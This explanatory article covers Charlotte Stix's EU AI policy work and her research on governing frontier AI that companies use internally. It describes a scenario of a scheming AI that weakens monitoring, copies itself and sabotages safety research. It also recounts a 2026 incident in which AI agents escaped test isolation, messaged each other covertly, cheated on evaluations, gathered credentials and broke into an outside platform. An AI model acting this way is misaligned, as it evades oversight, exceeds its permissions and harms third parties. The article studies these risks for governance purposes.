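# Charlotte Stix on EU AI policy and the governance of internally deployed frontier AI

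## Charlotte Stix's career and her writing on EU AI policy

Charlotte Stix researches AI governance, which covers the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. She started out in European Union policy, working for the European Commission, the EU's executive. She later coordinated the expert group whose ethics guidelines informed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. She now leads governance work at Apollo Research, a company that tests the most advanced AI models for hidden misbehaviour. Her focus has moved from government rules for AI products towards what AI companies do with their systems before anyone outside the company can use them.

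### Career

Stix studied philosophy at University College London, then philosophy and cognitive science at the London School of Economics. According to the CV on European Forum Alpbach's *Charlotte Stix* page, she was at the World Future Council in 2016 and 2017, and then worked until 2018 in the AI and robotics unit of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital directorate. There she oversaw €18 million in projects and contributed to the EU's AI strategy, according to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). She then moved to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and later to Eindhoven University of Technology for doctoral research on the ethics and regulation of AI. While at Eindhoven, she coordinated the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). She also ran the EuropeanAI Newsletter in her spare time, according to Knowledge4Innovation's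 *Charlotte Stix* page.

In November 2026, Apollo Research's *About Apollo* page listed Stix as Chief Governance Officer. Older pages, such as the World Economic Forum's *Charlotte Stix*, list her as Head of AI Governance. Apollo, which says it started in 2023, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Stix co-wrote most of her publications at Apollo, including *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the AI systems that companies use internally. She is the sole author of most of her EU papers.

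### The expert group and the origin of the AI Act

The Commission set up the AI HLEG in June 2018 and chose its 52 members through an open call. According to Stix's (2021) survey of the EU's AI ecosystem as of early 2019, 23 members came from industry, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. One of the group's two working groups drafted ethics guidelines, and the other drafted advice on investment and policy.

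The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out in April 2019. They set seven requirements for an AI system:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

The group also made 33 policy and investment recommendations. It closed in July 2020 after a one-year extension. Its final publications were a self-assessment checklist for developers and a paper applying its recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

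None of this was binding, but the guidelines gained legal weight because the Commission took them up. Stix recounts in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021) that the Commission's 2020 White Paper, which outlined a possible AI law, based the duties for "high-risk" AI systems on the seven requirements. The Commission also credits the group with guiding its legislative steps. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Both accounts come from people close to the process, though the overlap in wording is easy to check. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, were added during later negotiations and seem to draw little on the AI HLEG's work.

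Stix wrote the survey to correct an impression that the EU was not competing in AI. She concluded that the EU had a good framework for leading in "ethical AI" but was seriously weak in funding start-ups and keeping talent. Venture capitalists had invested about €6.5 billion in the EU in 2016, against €39.4 billion in the United States. The survey lists programmes and strategy documents, and Stix declined to judge whether they would be enough.

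Stix did similar work in the EuropeanAI Newsletter, which came out bi-monthly and had more than 1,900 subscribers while she was at Eindhoven. A September 2022 issue is available as a repost, a3space's *The EuropeanAI Newsletter* (2022). In its main item, Stix explains a new EU regulation on foreign subsidies, which matters for AI because it covers semiconductors and the EU and the United States had just promised each other to avoid a subsidy race in chips. Shorter items cover regulatory sandboxes under the draft AI Act and a European Parliament study on auditing datasets for bias. The issue carries a disclaimer that its contents are personal opinion.

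### Making ethics principles usable by governments

By 2020 companies, governments and research groups had published dozens of sets of AI ethics principles, but few had visibly influenced policy. In *Actionable Principles*, Stix tries to explain why, considering only principles addressed to governments. She counts principles as successful if a policy change can be traced back to their text, such as a law that refers to a particular passage or a government programme that carries out a recommendation.

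She allows for a charitable reading, since most of the documents were less than two years old and policy takes time, but she also criticizes the drafting. Drafters rarely plan who should carry out the principles or how, and they choose words that hide disagreement. In one review of such documents, more than 81% recommended something on safety and security, but this overstates the consensus because people differ over how safe is safe enough. "Fairness" has a similar problem, because technical researchers often use the legal vocabulary without its legal meaning. Lopsided participation may also lead to "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to hide commercial or political aims.

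Stix leaves the content of the principles alone and proposes three changes to the procedure.

Stix argues that the group should carry out **preliminary landscape assessments** before drafting, to find out what the technology can do, what the public and policymakers understand about it, and what existing law already covers. For example, the principle that AI should not unduly influence human agency is too broad for a ministry to act on. An assessment might show that technical tools miss some synthetic audio and video, that the public knows little about such media, and that California's law requiring bots to identify themselves does not cover everything an AI system produces. Drafters could then write something narrower. Her example of failure is a New York City task force on automated decision systems, whose recommendations critics called weak, partly because it lacked resources for this kind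 of groundwork. She gives no example from the AI HLEG here.

**Multi-stakeholder participation and cross-sectoral feedback.** Stix argues that a drafting group should be diverse and give an outsized say to those whom AI is most likely to harm. Because no group can hold all the relevant expertise, it also needs to consult outsiders. Most groups that consult do so once, before drafting, when they may not yet know what to ask and respondents have to guess what would be useful. Stix wants further rounds during drafting and after publication. The AI HLEG did both. In December 2018 it published a draft for comment and took feedback through the European AI Alliance, the Commission's open online forum, which had over 4,000 members. From June 2019 it tested its assessment list through two surveys, a feedback space on the forum, and 50 interviews with companies, each lasting a day.

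**Mechanisms to support implementation.** Principles should come with tools and some indication of who should use them. The AI HLEG's guidelines included technical methods, such as validation tests and research on making AI decisions explainable, and non-technical ones, such as standards, certification and regulation. Stix's own list also includes red teams (people who try to make a system fail), audit trails for outside auditors, and channels for employees to raise concerns safely.

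The advice is sensible, but the only evidence that it works comes from one success. Stix was also coordinating the AI HLEG while she wrote the paper. She discloses this and sees no conflict of interest, but because she helped run the process, she is not well placed to judge whether it explains the result.

Another, simpler explanation for the result is that the Commission appointed the group and then drafted the law, a connection Stix notes in her next paper. The group's principles might therefore have shaped the law even after a poor consultation. Looking at principles that went through similar procedures without such a sponsor could help test this. Stix mentions two other texts whose drafters took comments midway, Australia's AI ethics framework and New Zealand's draft algorithm charter, but she does not follow what became of them.

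Her measure of success is also open to challenge. Critics, including the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the AI HLEG, accused the group of yielding to industry and blurring the "red lines" that were meant to mark unacceptable uses of AI. Stix agrees that civil society had too few seats and suggests that the Commission hand-pick organisations such as the European Network Against Racism, but she takes no position on the wider criticism of the guidelines. This is a gap, because guidelines can become easier to act on by requiring less. She also does not return to the warning in her own survey that the sheer size of the AI Alliance might "dilute reasonable voices". The three propositions are probably best read as a practitioner's working advice, and her claim that such procedures make principles more likely to enter policy remains untested.

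### Agreement on policy without agreement on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) address a split among AI policy researchers between those who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who worry about far more capable future systems. They propose using "incompletely theorised agreements", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do, knowing that they disagree about why. This approach suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both camps might support rules against AI-generated disinformation, one to protect today's voters and the other to help ensure that society can still reason well when more powerful systems arrive.

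The argument for cooperation relies on three historical examples. A public quarrel between K. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 reduced nanotechnology to a caricature. By contrast, biologists set common standards for recombinant DNA at Asilomar in 1975, and a united community of scientists helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. These examples are illustrations more than evidence, because the three fields differed in many other ways.

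Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind may break down without warning when the technology changes, and that it may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is agreement on a vague value such as "responsible AI", which settles no policy but still discourages people from arguing about what it means. They propose tying any agreement to a concrete measure, for example a certification scheme with named safety tests.

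### Designing institutions for AI governance

In *Foundations for the Future* (2021), Stix discusses the new public bodies that laws like the AI Act would require. She considers the matter urgent because of path dependence. Institutions are hard to change once they exist, and governments in a crisis tend to use the ones they already have. She groups the design choices under purpose, geography and capacity, and applies them to a hypothetical European AI Agency. The European Parliament had called for such an agency in 2017 and 2019, and she thought one "not unlikely" within ten years.

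Purpose gets most of her attention. She describes four roles.

| Role | What it does | As a European AI Agency | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Aligns the efforts of its members | Helps 27 member states apply the AI Act consistently | More members make it more representative and slower |
| Analyser | Gathers data and draws conclusions | Tracks and forecasts AI progress as an observatory | Those who supply the data or frame the question can tilt the findings |
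| Developer | Writes proposals that governments are likely to adopt | Proposes new categories of high-risk AI | It needs distance from politics, yet politicians must act on its work |
| Investigator | Checks compliance with binding rules | Inspects the bodies that certify AI products | It needs independence from those it inspects and access to their internal records |

Real institutions would combine these roles. A body that both writes and enforces a rule has a good understanding of what compliance involves. A single large body also avoids having to coordinate several small ones, but it may adapt more slowly than a network would.

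Geography covers membership and jurisdiction. A group of like-minded countries can agree more easily and pool resources, but it can also drown out outsiders and may push them to join on terms that do not suit them. If countries build separate institutions, their rules may overlap or conflict.

On capacity, Stix argues that regulators need their own computing power, data and test facilities, and staff who can use them. Otherwise, companies may become the only source of information about what the technology can do, and may shape the rules to their own interests. The founding countries of a multinational body will also expect a share of its posts, possibly without regard to the expertise it needs.

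Stix does not rank the designs and mostly leaves out enforcement. This makes the framework hard to disprove, since almost any public body would fit some mixture of the four roles, though her specific warnings are easier to test.

### The EU AI Office in 2026

In its decision founding the AI Office, the European Commission (2024) placed it inside DG CONNECT, the directorate where Stix had once worked, and under that directorate's annual management plan, rather than making it an independent agency. In Stix's terms, the Office is a hybrid, because it supports national authorities, as a coordinator would, and also does some analysis. In November 2026, for example, it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

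The AI Office's investigative role is its newest. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It therefore has both the investigative and the enforcement powers that Stix had set aside.

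The AI Office is not independent of the Commission. Stix wanted her developer institution to act as an external "circuit breaker" that would examine blind spots on its own initiative, which a unit under a directorate's management plan can hardly do. An independent scientific panel partly makes up for this, because it can alert the Office to risks from particular models.

Her warnings about capacity hold up fairly well. The Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit and most of those with technical backgrounds, according to figures from Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly lower number for the staff who evaluate models. Either team is small for the job. Transformer's *Hiring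 struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes recruitment that takes months, a rule that staff must be EU citizens, and pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Stix had predicted something close to this last problem.

Her worry about slow coordination among many members also has some support. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would act as their single contact point, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

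In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. In 2021, Stix had proposed in-house test facilities as a remedy for dependence on companies for information. They would not have helped much in this case, because they let a regulator examine a model it knows about, and this incident began with systems being tested inside a company. Her later work at Apollo is largely about that situation.

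### Basic terms

That work uses terms that are mostly absent from her EU papers. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Scheming* is when an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could enable serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not it would do so in ordinary use. A *frontier safety policy* is a company's published commitments to run such tests and add safeguards when a model crosses set thresholds. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophe in a given setting.

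## What internal deployment is and why it could be dangerous

AI companies use their newest models internally before selling them, and never sell some of them. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025 by Stix and eight co-authors, argues that this practice needs its own governance. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had made the basic case that January in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It pointed out that a safety test just before release does nothing about harm that comes earlier. Someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could sabotage research while pursuing goals that nobody intended. *AI Behind Closed Doors* leaves theft aside, but adds a definition of internal deployment, an account of how internal systems may differ from public ones, and two detailed scenarios.

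### Definition

They define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". They consider only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, because small specialised tools rarely pose severe risks. A "system" includes the model and any prompts and databases attached to it.

The definition covers staff use of a helpful-only model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. AI companies experiment with such models but do not offer them to the public. Staff use counts as internal deployment even if the company sells a version of the same model that refuses harmful requests, because the two versions are different systems. This seems right, since the staff version fulfills requests that the public version refuses.

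The word "exclusively" in the definition rules out a model that a few selected customers can preview. However, the authors' list of who might have privileged access to an internal system includes participants in early-access programmes, outside testers and government partners, which is hard to reconcile with the definition. If a law copied the strict wording, a company could avoid it by showing a model to one customer while its own staff kept using the model. It would probably be better for the law to cover any system a company uses internally, whoever else has access to it.

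The definition also covers a model whose only user is an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence), as the authors expressly allow. The wording fits less well if the agent started the other model without anyone's approval, because the definition describes making a system available, and in this case no person decided to do so.

### How internal systems may differ from public ones

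Stix and her co-authors describe internal deployment by the system itself, the people who have access to it, and the work they give it.

Companies often restrict the models they sell, for example by limiting internet access or the ability to run code. Staff may use a version from before these limits were added. The authors expect some pressure to keep internal safeguards light, because safeguards often make a model less capable and because commercial reasons for caution, such as reputation, are weaker in-house. They call this expectation speculative, since outsiders know little about internal systems.

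Internal systems may also have greater affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to them. The authors sort the permissions involved into three kinds:

- *access*, such as reading the company's code and research or using its computing power
- *write*, such as producing the code that will train later models
- *execute*, such as merging that code, running experiments or directing other agents

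At the extreme, a system could have all three over its own training, or over the tools meant to monitor it. More permissions make a system more useful, which gives a company under competitive pressure a reason to grant them, but they also make the system harder to oversee. The authors had no public evidence about which permissions companies were granting.

A company could give privileged access to everyone who works there, including contractors, or only to chosen teams or a few leaders. Restricting access leaves fewer people who could misuse the system, but also fewer who could notice misuse. Access may include control of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. An employee with that control could tell the system to serve the employee's own interests.

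Privileged application is how people use this access. It ranges from getting help with everyday questions to having the system work as an independent colleague or replace an entire team.

### The argument

The case for concern rests on four claims:

- The most capable AI systems exist inside AI companies first.
- Competition and automated AI R&D (the use of AI to design, train or improve other AI) reward companies for keeping them there.
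- Systems inside a company may run with weaker safeguards than systems on sale.
- Nobody has a reliable way to ensure that an advanced system pursues the goals its developers intended.

A company has to build a model before it can release it, so the best systems exist inside companies first. The gap can last months or even more than a year. The authors found that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before release and Voice Engine, its voice-generation system, for over a year. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The authors call this evidence limited. It also provides little information about competitive secrecy. They commend OpenAI for using the Voice Engine delay to do safety research.

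### Do companies keep their best models to themselves?

The authors expect the gap to grow for two reasons. First, AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers at an AI company. If a company could turn hundreds of them into the equivalent of tens of millions, the gain might far exceed what it earns from selling access to its models. Second, if the first company to reach human-level AI takes most of the market, selling a near-final system would help rivals catch up. They think Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose only planned product is a superintelligent system, will probably keep every earlier model in-house.

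By 2026 the first of these incentives was real. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, and that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at customer prices. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase by June, and that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Campbell (2026) reports a more direct figure from September, Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work.

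These are the companies' own measurements, and people can still be involved in work that agents are "leading". At OpenAI, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents produced. In the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI says people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

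The prediction that companies would stop selling their best models has been less accurate. In August 2026 OpenAI was using its Astra model internally but describing it as "upcoming", and in September it still described its latest models as intended for deployment. Commercial pressure seems to have encouraged release. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. If that is accurate, competition to release models can weaken internal safeguards, as secret competition can.

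Companies hold some strong models back, though. In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models it did not intend to release, and one of them was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model at the time. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it withheld them to gain an edge over rivals, but a company can have powerful internal-only systems without deciding to leave the market.

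### The Hugging Face incident

That research model was the main one behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had meant to isolate many of the agents in its training runs from the internet and from one another. From May, agents found ways to leave messages for each other in a shared internal service and to get online through it. In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that got stuck on their tasks looked for solutions elsewhere, shared what they found, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messaging and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its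 involvement two days later. In that statement, OpenAI (2026) described the main model as "pre-release". A week later, it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

The incident makes the claim about weaker safeguards much less speculative. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some protections to measure the models' full abilities. It had also not applied the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, although these already covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents. Afterwards, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this may overstate how well they would have worked, because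 OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation. The evidence comes from testing at one company and does not show that companies generally leave everyday internal use unprotected.

It is also unclear whether the incident counts as internal deployment, because the model was being tested and some of the trouble began during training, before the model was in use. METR's version of the argument handles this better because it includes risks that arise while a company is still training a model. Rules that apply only once staff start using a system would have come too late to catch the early signs.

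Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the incident's immediate harm was limited and that observers regard it as the first real-world case of AI loss of control. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls it the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. According to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that they hear about every case.

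### Misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from what its developers intended. Stix and her co-authors write that this could happen if developers accidentally reward the wrong behaviour, or if a system behaves well in training but not in new circumstances. They also draw on the hypothesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for very different final goals. A misaligned system might then best achieve its goals by hiding them until it is hard to stop. They therefore consider scheming a likely result of misalignment, and they cite early, clumsy examples from controlled experiments.

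The Hugging Face incident supports part of this. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the model had reinforced cheating, including searches for hidden files and evaluation code. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group, which looks a lot like instrumental convergence.

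The incident is weaker evidence for scheming. OpenAI traces the behaviour to agents cheating on a test, not giving up on hard tasks and adopting one another's goals, and does not describe a long-term hidden plan. Some agents declined to take part. The incident shows that a system can do serious damage without scheming. This arguably strengthens the case for governing internal systems, but it does not test the authors' main scenario.

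### Loss of control through AI R&D

In that scenario, a company gives an advanced system the broad task of improving AI R&D. The system does excellent work at first, cutting the cost of training to a third, say, and the developers respond by giving it harder work, more resources and less supervision. Then it runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks, and people who try to change its objective. Working around a rule or securing extra computing power helps it succeed, and success reinforces the behaviour. Over time the system comes to pursue power and avoid oversight as stable goals, perhaps more strongly than its original task.

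Because the system is also helping to build its successors, it could alter their training, copy itself, weaken the monitoring or sabotage safety research that might expose it. By the time anyone noticed, millions of copies might be at work across the company and its partners, and the developers might be unable to regain control.

The scenario requires a misaligned system that is good at concealment and a company that keeps extending its trust without discovering the misalignment. The authors do not estimate how likely this is. A sceptic would be most likely to reject their assumption that some systems will scheme unless researchers solve the problem first.

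The unauthorised messaging at OpenAI in 2026 went on for about two months before the company understood it, so slow detection is realistic. But OpenAI's agents at the time seem to have been much better at breaking in than at staying hidden. Their activity crashed the internal service they depended on, and they interfered with each other's work.

OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself and remains aligned. It still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because it hopes such a system could help solve alignment. Stix and her co-authors worry about this use in particular, because a scheming system would be doing the research meant to detect it.

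### How much faster could progress become?

Automated R&D could also speed up progress so much that people no longer have time to check each new system. The authors illustrate this with a short calculation. They start from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, meaning that training a system to a given level of performance takes a third of the computing power it took a year earlier.

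If E₀ is the starting efficiency and *k* the yearly multiplier, efficiency after *t* years is

E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ

The authors suppose that AI raises *k* from 3 to 9. They solve 9ᵗ = 3 to find how long a year's worth of ordinary progress would then take. The answer is half a year, since 9^0.5 = 3.

Going from 3x to 9x a year triples the yearly multiplier but only doubles the exponential growth rate, because 9 is 3². They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, which is not quite right. Tripling the growth rate would give 3³, or 27x a year, and an ordinary year's progress would take four months, so their example is more cautious than their description of it.

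The same formula shows how much progress a company could make out of public view during a six-month delay before release:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Time for an ordinary year's progress | Efficiency gain during a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 12 months | 1.7x |
| 9x | 6 months | 3x |
| 27x | 4 months | 5.2x |

The calculation assumes a single speed-up that then stays constant. In the feedback loop that worries the authors, each new system would raise *k* again, so growth would be even faster. However, shortages of computing power, or tasks that only people can do, could keep growth well below these figures.

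So far progress seems to be slower than in the 9x case. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The calculation assumes roughly a doubling. The pace of research has therefore risen far less than the amount of code, which rose eightfold. OpenAI likewise warns that overall progress will probably lag behind its figures for agent use, because research has many bottlenecks.

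### Concentration of power

In the second scenario, a company, or a few people inside it, could use a sudden jump in AI capabilities to gain power that nobody else can check. This could happen even if the AI system is not misaligned.

Stix and her co-authors think such a jump could go undetected because it might come almost entirely from better software. Outsiders who watch for new data centres or large chip purchases would see nothing unusual. The company could then outcompete ordinary firms in almost any industry with a workforce of AI systems that run continuously and that it can copy at will. Regulators might respond too slowly, and workers would have little leverage over a company that hardly needs them.

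A company might gain political power without anyone planning it, if governments came to depend on its AI for strategic work. A small group might also seize power in a coup. In the authors' example, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new system and begin using it for their own ends. Coups have traditionally needed many people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. With a sufficiently capable AI, a small group could run manipulation campaigns, break into automated military systems or develop weapons in secret.

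Current evidence supports this scenario less than it supports loss of control. The scenario requires systems that outperform top experts at persuasion, strategy and cyber operations, and most versions also require a military that relies heavily on AI. The claim that outsiders would see no physical signs is also doubtful for now. OpenAI says that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, that computing power limits the pace of research, and that this limit may become tighter as other bottlenecks ease.

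The worry about information is better founded. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI models went from reproducing about 20% of the published studies in one benchmark in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. It adds that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published some of this evidence, but they chose what to measure and when to release it.

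### Does the argument depend on exclusive internal use?

A company can lose control of an AI system even if it doesn't keep the system to itself or delay its release for long. A scheming system could tamper with its successor's training in the weeks before its own release, or afterwards, while customers were using the same model. The danger comes from the permissions a system has inside the company and how closely people watch it, so exclusivity is a poor test of risk. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was not an internal-only research model, yet with its safeguards reduced it also reproduced one of the exploits used against Hugging Face and copied private data.

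For the same reason, restricting a single model may achieve less than it seems to. OpenAI put extra security limits on Astra in August 2026. In the workloads it analysed, the computing power its researchers used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the difference.

A company can concentrate power only if it stays ahead of everyone else long enough to turn its lead into an advantage that others cannot undo. At the 2025 pace, a six-month delay before release, like GPT-4's, would hide a 1.7x gain in efficiency, which rivals could probably match soon. If efficiency grew 27x a year, the same delay would hide as much progress as a year and a half at the 2025 pace.

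## How internal deployment could be governed

Before proposing anything new, Stix and her co-authors review more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, looking for rules that might already cover AI systems used only inside a company. They find that most of the texts define "deploy" more broadly than selling or publicly releasing a system. They "do not advocate for an extensive or creative interpretation" of these texts, but offer the review as groundwork for policy debate because it shows that legislators already have language for internal deployment.

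### US law

Three federal bills and one Vermont bill have the clearest wording, under which a company that operates an AI system for its own use counts as a deployer. The federal bills lapsed when the Congress considering them ended in January 2025, three months before the report came out. The Vermont bill would have required a risk assessment before deployment and test results one, six and twelve months afterwards.

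Two Colorado laws define deploying as using an AI system, which on its face includes internal use. Virginia's legislature approved similar wording, but the governor vetoed the bill in March 2025.

A broad definition of "deploy" does little to govern internal deployment if the duties attached to it address other risks. Colorado's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, and most of the similar state bills cover tools that make "consequential decisions". The paper's example, based on a Washington bill, is an AI company's internal system that assigns tasks to research engineers and might discriminate between them. A rule against such discrimination is sensible, but it would not address a system that sabotages research.

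California's SB 53, the most relevant US law, was still a proposal when the report was written, and the report mentions it only in a footnote about whistleblowers. As enacted, it requires large frontier developers to assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their models, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a later paper by one of the report's co-authors. The law mentions internal use explicitly, so its coverage does not have to be inferred from a definition.

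### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The EU AI Act arguably covers internal deployment. It applies to any provider, European or foreign, that places an AI system on the market or puts one into service in the Union. *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company that gives its European staff access to an internal system therefore seems to be putting that system into service, even if no customer uses it.

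This works fairly well for AI systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* extends it to AI models, but the text of the EU AI Act does not support that. Under *Article 2*, the Act covers providers of general-purpose models only if they place a model on the market. The difference between systems and models matters because the Act's main duties on catastrophic risk apply to models with "systemic risk", mostly the very capable ones. According to the European Commission, providers of these models must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

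Pistillo's paper offers a better route, through Recital 97 of the EU AI Act. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles of an EU law.) Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market when the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal models are usually part of a system, because a model needs an interface, and often tools and permissions, to do useful work. The European Commission likewise considers that an AI agent will typically be an AI system.

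This route is open to challenge because EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to override them. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company could argue that its internal research model never meets the definition and that the recital therefore doesn't apply to it.

Recital 97 also contains an exception for a company's own model used in "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, accordingly excludes these models from the exception. The frontier models that concern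 Stix and her co-authors would therefore rarely qualify for it.

The words "in the Union" are probably a bigger problem, because an American company could keep a system away from its European offices. Pistillo points out that the Act also applies when a system runs abroad and people in the Union use its output, for example when a US company sends an internal system's research results to staff in Europe. But that provision concerns systems, and Recital 97 brings in the underlying model only if the system is on the market or in service. Use of the output in the Union may therefore not be enough to trigger the duties for models with systemic risk.

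The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This fits the authors' reading, because the exemption would end when internal use begins. However, the European Commission's FAQ *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt period as the time before a system or model "is released on the market", which would seem to exempt internal use altogether. As a summary, the FAQ should not carry much weight against the article itself.

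Even on the authors' reading, Article 2(8) would probably exempt much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents were in training or testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated.

Article 2(6), which is binding, exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *AI Behind Closed Doors* wrongly dismisses this exemption on the grounds that it appears in a recital, which cannot override a binding article. Pistillo's paper accepts the exemption but argues that it is narrow.

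A general model that staff use for many kinds of work has no "sole purpose". Recital 25 of the EU AI Act also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which gets no exemption once a system is in service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave to study it would be scientific research, and finding ways to use the company's AI chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

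Pistillo recognises that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific and enormous, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. The hardest case is a system built specifically to automate AI research, because the same finding can both add to general knowledge and be used in the next product.

If their reading is broadly right, the position for a frontier model that a company never sells would probably be as follows:

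| Situation | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Staff in Paris use the model through an internal coding agent | The Act applies to the agent and the model |
| Only staff in California use the agent, and its output stays there | The Act does not apply |
| Staff in California send the agent's output to colleagues in Paris | The Act applies to the agent, but perhaps not to the model |
| The company is still training or testing the model | Article 2(8) exempts the work |

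The gaps matter less for models that a company later sells in Europe, because the duties on systemic risk then cover the whole life cycle, including development before release. In the paper's May 2026 revision, Pistillo still called the Act's application to internal deployment an open question.

### Lessons from other industries

The authors also looked at industries in which US regulators oversee dangerous products before they go on sale. One example is the test marketing of new chemicals, in which a manufacturer supplies a limited amount to a limited number of potential customers to see how the product does.

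A manufacturer must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical for commercial purposes. To test-market the chemical without this notice, it has to apply for an exemption and show that the test will not present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The application must include:

- all existing data on the chemical's health and environmental effects
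- the maximum quantity the manufacturer will make
- the maximum number of people who may receive the chemical or be exposed to it
- the length of the test, and how it differs from research and from full-scale production

The manufacturer then has to stay within the limits it has described.

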